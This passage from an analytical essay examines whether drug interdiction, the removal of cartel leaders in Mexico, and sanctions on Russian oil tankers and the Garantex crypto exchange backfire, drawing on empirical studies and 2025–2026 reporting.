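The cause is clearer in a study of American methamphetamine by Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, *The War on Drugs: Methamphetamine, Public Health, and Crime* (2009). In May 1995, US authorities shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make the drug nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia compared prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the sudden closure. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50% and admissions for treatment by 35%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

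The price of methamphetamine returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months. There was no sign of backfire, and fewer people were harmed for about a year. The case also shows what a raid can do when a dispersed trade depends on a few suppliers. Two companies, a tiny share of the people and businesses in the trade, supplied a large share of something that producers could not quickly replace.

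A larger shock may recently have hit fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most US overdose deaths. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) combines US and Canadian government data with discussions among users on Reddit, and suggests that a major disruption began in 2023. Caulkins, who has doubts about seizures, co-wrote the paper. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became scarcer and weaker, probably because China tightened controls on precursor chemicals.

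The paper's wording, as quoted in Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026), is only "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which counts against explanations that rest on American policy alone. But many things changed in those years, and every comparable market was affected too. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts a temporary shortage as one possible contributor, but also points to safer drug use and wider access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions a grimmer theory, that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

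The best evidence that supply matters for cocaine comes from coca cultivation. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, describes a working paper in which the economist Xinming Du and three colleagues attribute at least part of the drug's earlier decline to an aggressive Colombian campaign against coca plantations. Du links the boom that followed to 1,000 to 1,500 additional overdose deaths in the United States each year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026). These results count against the broad view that attacks on drug supply are always futile, but they do not contradict NarcoLogic, which does not cover interventions at the source.

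### The US boat strikes since 2025

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats it suspected of carrying drugs, killing the people on board. It announced its 73rd strike on 30 November 2026 and had by then killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The government has published little evidence about who the dead were, and legal analysts have condemned the strikes as executions without trial. Drug boats on the targeted routes mainly carry cocaine.

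President Trump has repeatedly claimed that the strikes cut drug traffic by sea by 97% or 98%. Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Is President Donald Trump right that drugs entering the US by sea*, rates the claim false. Seizures by the air and marine arm of US Customs and Border Protection did fall by 98% between July and November 2025. But the Coast Guard makes most seizures at sea, and it seized far more in fiscal year 2025 than in earlier years. Neither figure is strong evidence of the strikes' effect, because the first compares two single months and the second covers a year that ended in September 2025, when the strikes had barely started. Seizures also depend on how hard agencies look. Most drug boats unload in Central America or Mexico, as the analyst Adam Isacson told Michigan Public (2026), and the cocaine continues to the United States by land.

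Analysts at the US Drug Enforcement Administration found that in the first two months the strikes disrupted smuggling routes and raised both cocaine prices and drug-related violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that prices later returned to their previous level and that the analysts saw no noticeable lasting effect on availability. Purity also remained high, which suggests that dealers did not need to dilute their supply.

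The DEA analysts say smugglers have shifted from speedboats to larger vessels and to aircraft that fly east to Guyana and Suriname, and have moved into waters close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire. They also allege that traffickers on Colombia's La Guajira peninsula pay officials to reveal where US ships are. *Trump's Deadly Crusade Exposed as Disastrous Flop* (Kimmins, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more smugglers bolting metal containers of cocaine to the hulls of cargo ships. Others mix the drug into charcoal, cement or fruit pulp and extract it after delivery. These changes resemble the scattering in NarcoLogic, although smugglers were using several of these methods long before the strikes.

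The detours presumably cost money. A Pentagon spokesman argues that adaptation is a sign of pressure, and according to Kimmins, experienced US drug officials concede that the strikes raise costs and frighten crews. But an Ecuadorian naval intelligence official told reporters that cartels would accept freight costs five or even ten times higher. The losses have been small relative to the trade. US officials value the destroyed cargo at $1.5 billion. At Florida's current wholesale price of about $14,000 a kilogram, that would be 107 tonnes, or less than 3% of world production in 2024. If the officials used a lower price, the same value would represent more cocaine. The Coast Guard seized 225 tonnes in one year by ordinary means, according to Fortune (2025).

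This evidence doesn't prove that the strikes increased the supply of cocaine. The wholesale price in Florida has halved in five years, but most of that period came before the strikes, and world production quadrupled between 2014 and 2024. Given that growth, the strikes could have had a modest benefit even if the price held steady, since it might otherwise have fallen further.

The case for backfire is stronger if backfire means making the next intervention harder. Traffickers who once moved cocaine in speedboats, which patrols could board, now also ship it among legitimate cargo. Investigators have also lost sources. They usually use low-level informants to build cases against a trafficking organisation's managers and bosses, but a DEA official told reporters that the agency was pulling such informants out of the field so that American strikes would not kill them.

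## Killing and arresting cartel leaders in Mexico

Arresting drug bosses carries its own risks, and Mexico has done it on a large scale. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón sent 6,500 federal troops to the state of Michoacán, and by 2011 the deployment had grown to about 45,000. The campaign differed from earlier ones mainly in its "kingpin strategy" of removing the leaders of trafficking organisations. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) reports that the government captured or killed more than 25 top leaders and 160 lieutenants in six years, while drug-related violence rose by almost 300%. The drug market survived because American demand and the routes north remained.

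The rise in violence alone does not show that the strategy caused it. The president's security spokesman, Alejandro Poiré, argued that the government intervened where gangs were already at war. Three studies have tried to address this objection by estimating how many people would have died without the intervention.

### Three estimates of the effect on homicide

*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) used local elections as a natural experiment. Mexican mayors appoint the municipal police chief, and mayors from the president's National Action Party (PAN) were more likely to ask for federal help against traffickers. Dell compared municipalities that the PAN narrowly won with ones it narrowly lost, using 152 races from 2007 and 2008 decided by no more than five percentage points. Chance largely decides such close races, so the narrow losses show roughly what would have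 happened in the narrow wins if another party had won. The two groups were similar on 25 characteristics, including income and schooling, and in their homicide rates over the previous 17 years. Dell then fitted one line relating the homicide rate to the PAN's margin among the wins and another among the losses. The gap between the lines at a margin of zero is the estimated effect of a PAN victory on the homicide rate.

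A narrow PAN win led to about 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 residents each year throughout the mayor's three-year term. The rate of these killings rose 5.5-fold where the PAN narrowly won, compared with roughly doubling where it narrowly lost. Overall homicides were still higher where the PAN had narrowly won after the next mayors took office.

Dell's study measures the effect of a crackdown, and removing leaders was only one part of that crackdown. Calderón and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the study for lacking a direct measure of government action. Dell does have indirect evidence, since arrests of high-level traffickers, though still rare, were about twice as common after narrow PAN wins.

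Calderón and colleagues studied removals directly, with data on 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed by the end of 2010. For each municipality where this happened, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of municipalities without removals. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the homicide counts in those other places, the mix is

w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …,

where no weight w is negative and the weights add up to one. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the municipality's own homicide record over the previous five and a half years. What the mix did next was their estimate of what would have happened without the removal.

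In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of males aged 15 to 39, a proxy for gang killings, were 36.5% above the comparison, and homicides in the rest of the population were 34% above it. After six months there was no statistically significant excess in the same municipality, but in neighbouring ones killings in the general population ran about 30% above the comparison for the next six months. The estimates for leaders rest on only 13 municipalities. Removing a lieutenant had no detectable effect in the same municipality, but it raised gang killings by about 25% in neighbouring municipalities that had a port, an airport, a rail hub or a border crossing.

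Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015) give a higher estimate of the effect of removals in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, a working paper whose later version appeared in the Journal of Health Economics in 2018. They studied the first leader or regional lieutenant the government captured from each of five cartels or alliances between August 2007 and December 2008. The homicide rate in the municipality of capture rose by about 80% and stayed high for at least a year. In distant municipalities where the same cartel operated, it rose by 7% at first and by 18% after a year. Neighbouring municipalities without that cartel had no clear change, which suggests that the disruption spread through the organisation and not just to nearby places.

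This effect is larger and lasts longer than the one Calderón and colleagues found, perhaps partly because it includes the effects of later captures, which the first capture may have made more likely. The estimate also depends on at most five places of capture, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Lindo and Padilla-Romo calculate that these captures led to about 11,600 extra homicides by the end of 2010, accounting for roughly a quarter of the rise in the national homicide rate. Dell roughly estimates that crackdowns as a whole account for at least half of that rise.

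Poiré's objection is weaker against these results than against the raw trend, because homicides did not rise unusually before the captures that Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied, and most of the major military operations they examined did not set off an increase. The Cato Institute's *Does capturing drug kingpins reduce violence?* cites similar evidence from Colombia, where research on the extradition of the drug boss known as Don Berna found an average of 1.2 extra homicides a year within 250 metres of a school from 2009 to 2013.

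### From a removal to a war

Traffickers can't enforce their agreements about territory in court, so they rely on the threat of force, and a leader's arrest makes that threat less credible. Lieutenants within the cartel also compete for the vacant post, and a losing faction may break away with its own gunmen and routes. Dell records that the number of major trafficking organisations in Mexico rose from six in 2007 to 16 by 2011, with groups splitting over leadership disputes.

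Rivals also see a chance to take territory from a weakened cartel. In Dell's data, a narrow PAN win added about 31 drug-related homicides per 100,000 where a major cartel held the municipality and a rival held land next door. Where a major cartel had no rival next door, the estimate was nine and could have been due to chance, and where only a local gang operated, it was close to zero. Succession fights should break out wherever a cartel loses its boss, whether or not it has a rival next door, so this pattern suggests that attacks by rivals caused many of the deaths.

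A town full of soldiers can still be worth fighting over, because crackdowns end and whoever holds the town afterwards can expect years of income from smuggling and extortion. The attackers also had little to fear from the courts. Fewer than 20% of Mexican homicides led to an arrest, and in the state of Chihuahua only 3.6% of homicides in 2010 had led to one by the end of 2011.

The public also suffers when a cartel's chain of command breaks. Calderón and colleagues suggest that local cells find long-distance smuggling too hard to organise without their bosses and turn to kidnapping and extortion. This would explain why killings in the general population rose later in neighbouring areas. In Tijuana, however, it apparently mattered which leader the government removed. The researchers report that one faction of the local cartel favoured kidnapping, while the other preferred to concentrate on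 drugs. After the arrest of the first faction's leader in January 2010, the other regained control and restrained its members from kidnapping.

Crackdowns also push drug traffic elsewhere, as interdiction did in Central America. Dell predicted where it would go by calculating the shortest road route from each drug-producing municipality to a US entry point, treating a municipality as impassable once a narrowly elected PAN mayor took office. When a predicted route moved into a new municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18%, and the monthly chance of a drug-related homicide rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell did not use seizure data to predict the routes, so the rise in seizures is a fair test of the model.

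### Violence and strength

The kingpin strategy backfired when judged by the number of killings. All three studies, using different baselines, find more deaths than there would otherwise have been. These deaths don't show that the cartels became stronger. None of the studies tracks the income or membership of a cartel that lost its leader, and in Dell's explanation, rivals attacked because the cartel had become weaker. An organisation that splits into three has probably lost money and reach as well. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* also argues that removing leaders should weaken criminal groups. It expects violence to fall for a time before the groups fragment, but the three homicide studies found no such fall.

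The drug trade seems to have continued, with more groups running it. Dell notes that Mexican heroin gained a larger share of the US market during the crackdown and considers a large, lasting fall in drug use unlikely, although nobody knows what would have happened without the crackdown. With 16 organisations, the government has more leaders to find and more parties to include in any truce. But smaller groups may be easier for ordinary police to handle, so fragmentation does not clearly make the next intervention harder.

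An organisation can become stronger when the state removes a rival's leader. This resembles the competitive release described earlier, in which a drug kills the sensitive parasites and the resistant ones multiply. The recent war in Sinaloa may be an example.

### The Sinaloa cartel since July 2024

In July 2024, US agents in Texas arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, and Joaquín Guzmán López, a son of the imprisoned leader "El Chapo" Guzmán. By September, Zambada's followers, La Mayiza, were at war with Los Chapitos, the faction of Guzmán's sons. Mexican authorities had tied 3,244 homicides and 3,836 disappearances to the conflict by May 2026, according to Latin Times' *La Mayiza Gains Ground Against Los Chapitos Following Rocha Moya Indictment* (2026).

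That is about 160 homicides a month, but the count is disputable. Some of the missing are probably dead, so a fall in recorded homicides could mean only that killers were hiding more bodies. Officials also have to decide which killings count as drug-related, and Calderón and colleagues warn that local police and prosecutors have incentives to misreport them. In Dell's study, narrow PAN wins raised the official rate of drug-related homicides by 33 per 100,000 but the overall homicide rate by 57 per 100,000, which suggests that the authorities missed many gang killings.

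The war began soon after the arrests, but it is a poor test of whether removing leaders alone causes violence. Zambada says that Guzmán López kidnapped him and delivered him to the Americans. His followers therefore wanted to avenge a betrayal as well as replace a leader, and they might not have gone to war over an ordinary arrest.

A third group, led by Fausto Isidro Meza Flores ("Chapo Isidro"), gained from the fighting. It descended from the Beltrán Leyva organisation, whose leader's capture in January 2008 is among those that Lindo and Padilla-Romo studied. *El Chapo Isidro y Los Mayos* (Flores, 2026) reports that the group sided with La Mayiza and expanded in northern Sinaloa as the fighting weakened its rivals. *Two Years On, the Sinaloa Cartel War Changes Shape* (Dudley, Dittmar and Bonello, 2026) reports that Chapo Isidro was still gaining ground in October 2026. Arrests in another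 organisation may thus have strengthened the group, though it might have grown anyway.

Mexico's armed forces arrested Chapo Isidro and 15 other members of the group on 20 November 2026. Global News' *Violence erupts in northern Mexico after capture of cartel leader, killing 11* (2026) describes a firefight and widespread chaos. The Rio Times' *Sinaloa Toll Climbs After Cartel Boss Arrest* (2026) identifies the 11 dead as four soldiers and seven attackers, and mentions unconfirmed reports of 17 civilian deaths. *Chapo Isidro’s Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War* (Dittmar, 2026) says the arrest could shift the balance between the two factions but sees no sign of the war ending. If this arrest follows the pattern Calderón and colleagues found, most of the extra gang killings will come before late May 2027.

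### When removing leaders works

Governments also kill and capture the leaders of insurgent and terrorist groups, sometimes with better results. Calderón and colleagues summarise the main studies. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) compared successful attempts to remove insurgent leaders with failed ones. Whether a raid finds its target depends partly on luck, so the failed attempts are a reasonable baseline. Insurgencies were more likely to end after successful attempts, and insurgent attacks decreased. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that terrorist groups that lost their leaders were significantly more likely to die out.

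Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found nearly the opposite, that removing leaders often prolonged groups that would otherwise have dissolved. Johnston's comparison is probably the most convincing of the three, because a government may find it easier to catch the leaders of groups that are already failing. But the end of a group is a different outcome from the number of killings in a town, since a cartel could collapse while its successors kept fighting.

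Price argues that removing a leader works when the group depends on that leader and cannot easily find a replacement. Mexican cartels meet neither condition well. Semi-autonomous cells run the daily business, partly so that no captured trafficker can reveal much, and the profits attract many would-be leaders. A defeated cartel also leaves behind routes still worth fighting for, whereas an insurgency that depends on one leader's authority or cause may leave much less to inherit.

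How the authorities act after an arrest probably matters too. In Baja California, violence rose after a large federal intervention and later declined, and officials often present the state as a success. When the intervention began, the president's party held the governorship and the mayor's office in Tijuana. In Ciudad Juárez, where another party held both posts, local and federal police distrusted each other. Two places are too few to settle the question, but Dell also cites a study of close elections in which Durante and Gutierrez (2013) argue that coordination between municipalities can reduce drug violence.

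Another approach is to make enforcement depend on how violent a group is. Benjamin Lessing's *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (2012) compares Brazil, Mexico and Colombia and finds that crackdowns were more likely to succeed when the state used force only against violent traffickers, as in some of Rio de Janeiro's favelas. Attacking every cartel regardless of its behaviour, as Mexico did, gives none of them a reason to avoid violence. Dell similarly recommends that Mexico prioritise deterring and punishing murder over reducing drug traffic.

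## Sanctions on Russian oil tankers and the crypto exchange Garantex

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments have used sanctions to try to reduce the money it can spend on the war. Like drug enforcement, these sanctions are partial, because Russia can still trade with countries that have not joined them. Russia assembled a fleet of oil tankers that do not need Western insurers. Customers of Garantex, a sanctioned cryptocurrency exchange, moved to a successor and a new rouble-backed digital token. Sanctions like these may deny Russia money but still leave it with a stronger evasion network, which would make the next round less effective.

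### The oil price cap

Crude oil exports made up 6% of Russia's GDP in 2021, and all fossil-fuel exports 14%, according to Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*. Russia exports so much oil that removing it from the market would have raised prices everywhere, and Russia would have earned more on whatever it could still sell. In December 2022 the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada therefore tried to keep the oil flowing while reducing Russia's income from it. The EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. For oil bound for countries such as India, China and Turkey, the coalition set a maximum price, at first $60 a barrel for crude. Shipping companies, insurers and banks that help sell oil above the maximum price risk sanctions themselves, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland*.

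The cap depends on Western dominance of shipping services. In 2022 Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers, and ports are reluctant to admit a tanker without credible oil-spill insurance. A seller who needed Western insurance or a Greek tanker had to accept the capped price, but one with other ships and insurers could ignore it.

Suppose that crude sells for $80 a barrel, the cap is $60 and evasion costs Russia $10 a barrel in discounts, shipping and insurance. Russia earns $60 a barrel by using Western ships and $70 by evading, so each tanker carrying 700,000 barrels brings in an extra $7 million per voyage. If a share s of the oil travels on evading ships, the average cost of the sanctions to Russia, per barrel, is

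s × c + (1 − s) × (P − C),

where P is the market price, C is the cap and c is the cost of evasion. That comes to $17 if 30% of the oil evades the cap, $13 if 70% does and $10 if all of it does. Evasion erodes the benefit of the sanctions without eliminating it, provided that evasion costs something and the sanctions do not push up the market price. Lowering the cap takes more from oil on Western ships, but also gives Russia more reason to stop using them.

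Russia's choice of ships has moved with the price much as this calculation predicts. In early July 2026, the price of its main export blend, Urals, fell below both the EU and US caps. That month, the share of Russian crude on tankers linked to G7 countries rose to its highest level in a year, as Lin (2026) reported for S&P Global. In October, the average price of Russian oil exports reached $102.70 a barrel, and the share on evading ships rose. The EU has frozen its cap on crude at $44.10 until July 2027, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026).

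### The shadow fleet

Analysts call these evading ships the shadow fleet. They are mostly ageing tankers with obscure owners, working outside Western insurance and oversight. Some had already carried Iranian or Venezuelan oil under earlier sanctions, and Western owners sold others into the fleet. Shell companies own many of the ships and move them between national registries. Crews transfer cargoes between ships at sea or switch off the transponders that broadcast a ship's position.

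According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, Russia used 285 tankers to export oil by sea in October 2026, 184 of which belonged to the shadow fleet. Those 184 tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels exported each day, or 67%. The institute's growth rates imply a share of about 58% a year earlier. In October, the shadow fleet carried 78% of crude exports but only 33% of refined products. Wickenden (2026), of the Finnish think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), used a different method in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* and estimated the overall share at about 63%.

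About 93% of the shadow tankers used in October were more than 15 years old, so Russia will have to keep replacing them. The fleet also has little spare capacity. In June 2026 Ukrainian strikes on refineries left Russia with more crude to export, and KSE Institute found the fleet too small to carry the extra oil. Russia had to use more Western shipping, as S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026) reports.

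#### Dark shipping and world prices

Some tankers switch off their transponders to avoid detection, a practice known as "dark shipping". *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a machine-learning model that sorts ships into groups to identify dark tankers and follow their cargoes. It estimates that these ships carried 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month from 2017 to 2023, or about 2.2 million barrels a day. The period includes Western sanctions on Iran, Syria, North Korea and Venezuela as well as Russia. A column on the same research, reposted by Sea and Job, reports that recorded Russian exports fell after the 2022 sanctions while dark shipments of Russian oil more than doubled.

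These shipments reduce the effect of sanctions on world prices. Oil that Western countries refuse is sold at a discount to buyers elsewhere, above all in China, who then need less oil from other suppliers. *The Dark Side of Shipping*, from the Kleinman Center, reports that sanctions would have raised world prices substantially more without dark shipping. That estimate depends on the model used to simulate a world without dark ships. If it is right, evasion helped the coalition keep oil affordable but also let Russia go on selling it.

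### The money denied to Russia

Urals sold for more than $30 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark, in early 2023, soon after the cap and the EU's import ban began. By 2024 the gap had more than halved. Russia's finance ministry reported oil and gas revenue of about 11.6 trillion roubles in 2022, 8.8 trillion in 2023 and 11.1 trillion in 2024. The recovery fits the view in *Oil Market Interventions and Consequences*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that embargoes and price caps had only a modest effect on Russian state finances.

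The pressure looked more effective in 2025. Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24%, and Urals crude ended the year at $33 to $34 a barrel in the country's western ports, according to Odessa Journal. In the 12 months to February 2026, Russia exported 6% more crude than before the invasion but earned 18% less from it than in the previous year, according to CREA research cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). World oil prices had also fallen, so sanctions account for only part of the loss.

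War in the Middle East then reversed the trend. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off much of the Gulf's oil. Urals rose from about $45 a barrel to a peak of $113.89 in April. To ease the shortage, the US Treasury paused its sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. Fortune's *U.S. extends waiver on Russian oil sanctions to ease Iran war shortages* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary extended the pause only days after ruling out an extension. gCaptain's *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver Through June as Oil Markets Tighten* (2026) reports another extension, to 17 June.

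Russia earned $11.4 billion from oil exports in December 2025 and $21.1 billion in October 2026, according to KSE Institute. Its earnings had already reached $17.5 billion in September, even though export volumes in August and September were the lowest since the invasion. Russia was selling less oil for much more money, which the designers of the price cap had feared would happen under a full embargo.

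Russia's oil and gas revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 5.47 trillion roubles, 17% less than a year earlier. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to Ukrainian attacks on oil infrastructure, lower production and a stronger rouble, which reduces the rouble value of oil sold in dollars. The government also pays refiners to keep domestic fuel cheap, and those payments rise with world prices. The fall is therefore poor evidence that sanctions are working.

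The price discount is a better measure. In October 2026 it averaged $22.30 a barrel, or about 18% of the undiscounted price, according to KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026). At that month's volume of 6.8 million barrels a day, it was worth about $4.7 billion. Russia's loss from sanctions was smaller, because Urals was already slightly cheaper than Brent before the war, attacks on ports and ships have made Russian cargoes riskier to collect, and traders with Russian connections may keep some of the difference. But the loss is probably still billions of dollars a month, so by this measure the oil sanctions have not backfired.

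Stricter enforcement could cut Russia's oil revenue further. Tankers outside the shadow fleet carried 22% of Russia's seaborne crude in October, and it's hard to believe that the sellers accepted $44.10 a barrel when the average export price was above $100. Wickenden calculates that a fully enforced cap of $30 on crude, with lower caps on refined products, would have reduced that month's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter, or €3.4 billion.

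### Listing individual tankers

Western governments also put individual tankers on sanctions lists, which closes ports to them and deters buyers, banks and insurers from handling their cargo or business. KSE Institute (2026) reported in January that 621 oil tankers had been listed by at least one of six Western jurisdictions, and that only 135 of those loaded Russian oil in December 2025. American listings had the strongest effect. About 15% of US-listed ships continued to load in Russia between August and December. A foreign bank or refinery that deals with a US-listed ship can lose access to the dollar system, which is a much bigger threat than exclusion from a European port.

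These figures cover only the listed ships, so they don't show how the listings affected the trade. Some old tankers would have stopped carrying Russian oil anyway, and Russia could replace those that left. By October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil by CREA's count and unlisted ones carried about 3%, so nearly the whole working shadow fleet is now sanctioned.

Selection probably explains part of this, as in the model of easy and hard hosts. Owners who also want Western customers lose the most from a listing, so they leave the trade first. The ships that remain tend to have managers, insurers and buyers that Western governments can't easily pressure. In October, Chinese managers handled 39% of the shadow fleet's exports and Russian managers 26%. Russian companies insured 78 of the 184 shadow tankers, and 70 of those 78 were already under sanctions.

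The fleet has also changed its flags. Every merchant ship must register with a country and fly its flag, and Western governments pressed registries in smaller countries to expel shadow tankers. Some tankers then moved to registries in other countries. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, 20 of them previously registered in Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve of the 41 have since changed flags again, mostly to Russia's.

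| Shadow fleet, by CREA's count | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships under false flags | 112 | 40 |
| Russian-flagged tankers delivering Russian oil | 20 | 62 |
| Share of the fleet's Russian oil under the Russian flag | 6% | 47% |

Most of the 107 tankers that have joined Russia's registry since January 2025 were already under sanctions when they switched, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian flag* (2026). WiredGov's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, attributes part of this shift to pressure on other registries.

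Switching to the Russian flag makes the fleet easier to identify but harder to stop. A foreign navy may board a ship flying a false flag at sea because the ship has no valid nationality, whereas a Russian-flagged tanker has Russia's protection. European countries have begun to inspect and board shadow tankers on the route from the Baltic, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that Russian warships now escort some of them. The switch also undermines an otherwise sensible Brookings proposal that flag states require adequate insurance, because Russia is unlikely to enforce a Western insurance rule against its own oil exports.

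By this second measure, the sanctions have backfired. Without them, Russia would have had no reason to build a fleet independent of Western services. Now that it has one, a ban on those services would affect about a third of its seaborne oil. Still, the fleet costs money to run, and the discount suggests that it is a poor substitute for normal trade.

Governments have responded by extending their lists to the fleet's suppliers. *21st package of sanctions*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) in July 2026, adds 41 vessels to the 632 already listed and targets a crewing agency for the first time. The new vessels include five that refuel shadow tankers, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*. In November the EU listed another 113 people and organisations for financing the war or supporting the fleet, according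 to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026). If fuel and crews are scarcer than old tankers, targeting them may achieve more than listing more ships, much as closing two chemical suppliers briefly crippled American methamphetamine production.

### Garantex, Grinex and A7A5

Sanctions on Russian banks also made it harder to move money in and out of the country, and cryptocurrency offered a way around the banks. Garantex, which began in Estonia in 2019, was one of the main exchanges for Russian customers. It lost its Estonian licence in 2022 after regulators found links to criminal wallets and failings in its money-laundering controls. The US Treasury sanctioned it the same year.

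The listing barred Americans from dealing with Garantex but did not shut it down. US prosecutors say the exchange then moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that American companies could not recognise and block them. The prosecutors estimate that it handled at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency transactions between 2019 and early 2025.

On 6 March 2025 the US Secret Service, working with German and Finnish authorities, seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency. The US Justice Department unsealed charges against two executives the next day, and Indian police later arrested one of them, Aleksej Besciokov. The US Treasury says Garantex then moved its customers and funds to a new exchange called Grinex (Finance Magnates, *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*).

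Grinex openly promoted itself as a response to the freeze, according to Digital Money Box's *US Treasury Doubles Down, Hits Crypto Exchange Garantex with Second Sanction*. In April the analytics firm Global Ledger reported that Grinex and Garantex used the same infrastructure, according to FinanceFeeds' *US Sanctions Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Again, Targets Its Successor Grinex*. The Treasury did not list Grinex until 14 August, five months after the seizure. It also listed Garantex again, this time for handling more than $100 million for ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals, according to Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025).

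The exchanges used a token called A7A5 to repay Russian customers whose money the authorities had frozen. A7A5 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one rouble. FinanceFeeds names the Russian bank Promsvyazbank as the company behind its launch. Most stablecoins are tied to the dollar, and their issuers can freeze tokens at the request of Western police. A token with a Russian bank behind it avoids that risk. But A7A5 seems to have appeared a few weeks before the seizure, so the seizure probably brought it customers but did not prompt its creation.

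Estimates of its use vary widely. Digital Money Box reports $9.3 billion in transactions by August 2025, while the analytics firm Chainalysis counted about $51 billion by the end of July. The lower figure may cover only one exchange. Neither figure measures how much money Russia gained, because the same tokens can change hands many times.

The EU has since widened its measures. Lupicinio's *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia* explains that in April 2026 the EU listed the Kyrgyz operator of a platform that trades A7A5 and banned dealings with crypto providers based in Russia. In July it barred transactions with 14 more platforms in Georgia, Panama, the United Arab Emirates, the Marshall Islands, Kyrgyzstan and Belarus. It also targeted new African links of A7, the payments network associated with the token. For the first time, the EU can ban dealings with every crypto provider in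 a country that Russia uses to evade sanctions. This could save it from listing successor platforms one at a time, but it would also hurt legitimate businesses in that country.

The seizure denied Garantex's operators and customers at least $26 million, disrupted the business and led to an arrest. That is a small gain compared with the billions that later passed through the token A7A5. Western authorities cannot freeze A7A5 through its issuer, and the evasion network now involves several countries, so it is probably harder to disrupt than Garantex was. But the token existed before the seizure, and the network might have spread anyway, so the evidence for backfire is weaker here than for the tankers.

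### Evasion networks after sanctions end

Evasion networks can also do harm after the sanctions that produced them end. Political scientist Peter Andreas's *Criminalizing Consequences of Sanctions* (2005) examines the embargo on Yugoslavia during the wars of the 1990s, which officials and businesspeople in Yugoslavia and neighbouring countries worked with smugglers to evade. According to a summary of the findings quoted in The Dish's *The Problem With Sanctions* (2009), these criminal networks can outlast sanctions and continue to corrupt public life.

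Yugoslavia was also at war and breaking apart, which would have helped smugglers under any trade policy. Andreas tried to account for this by comparing Yugoslavia with other cases, including Croatia, which faced an arms embargo but not the wider trade sanctions. But with so few countries, it is hard to say how much of the later corruption came from the embargo.

Middlemen have a financial interest in keeping such networks running. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how Dubai became a hub for trade between American and Iranian firms in the 1990s. Tighter US sanctions on Iran appeared mainly to raise the profits of Emirati traders, even though the Emirates had become a US military ally in 1994. Successful smugglers in Central America similarly profit when interdiction raises the price of cocaine.

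The sanctions are still in force, so nobody can yet say whether Russia's network will outlast them. The July 2026 figures suggest that some of the business would return to Western ships if that were legal. Most of the tankers are also near the end of their working lives. The trading companies, managers and payment systems have no such limit and could serve the next country under sanctions, as some shadow tankers did when they moved from the Iranian and Venezuelan trades to Russia's.

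### Sudden or gradual pressure

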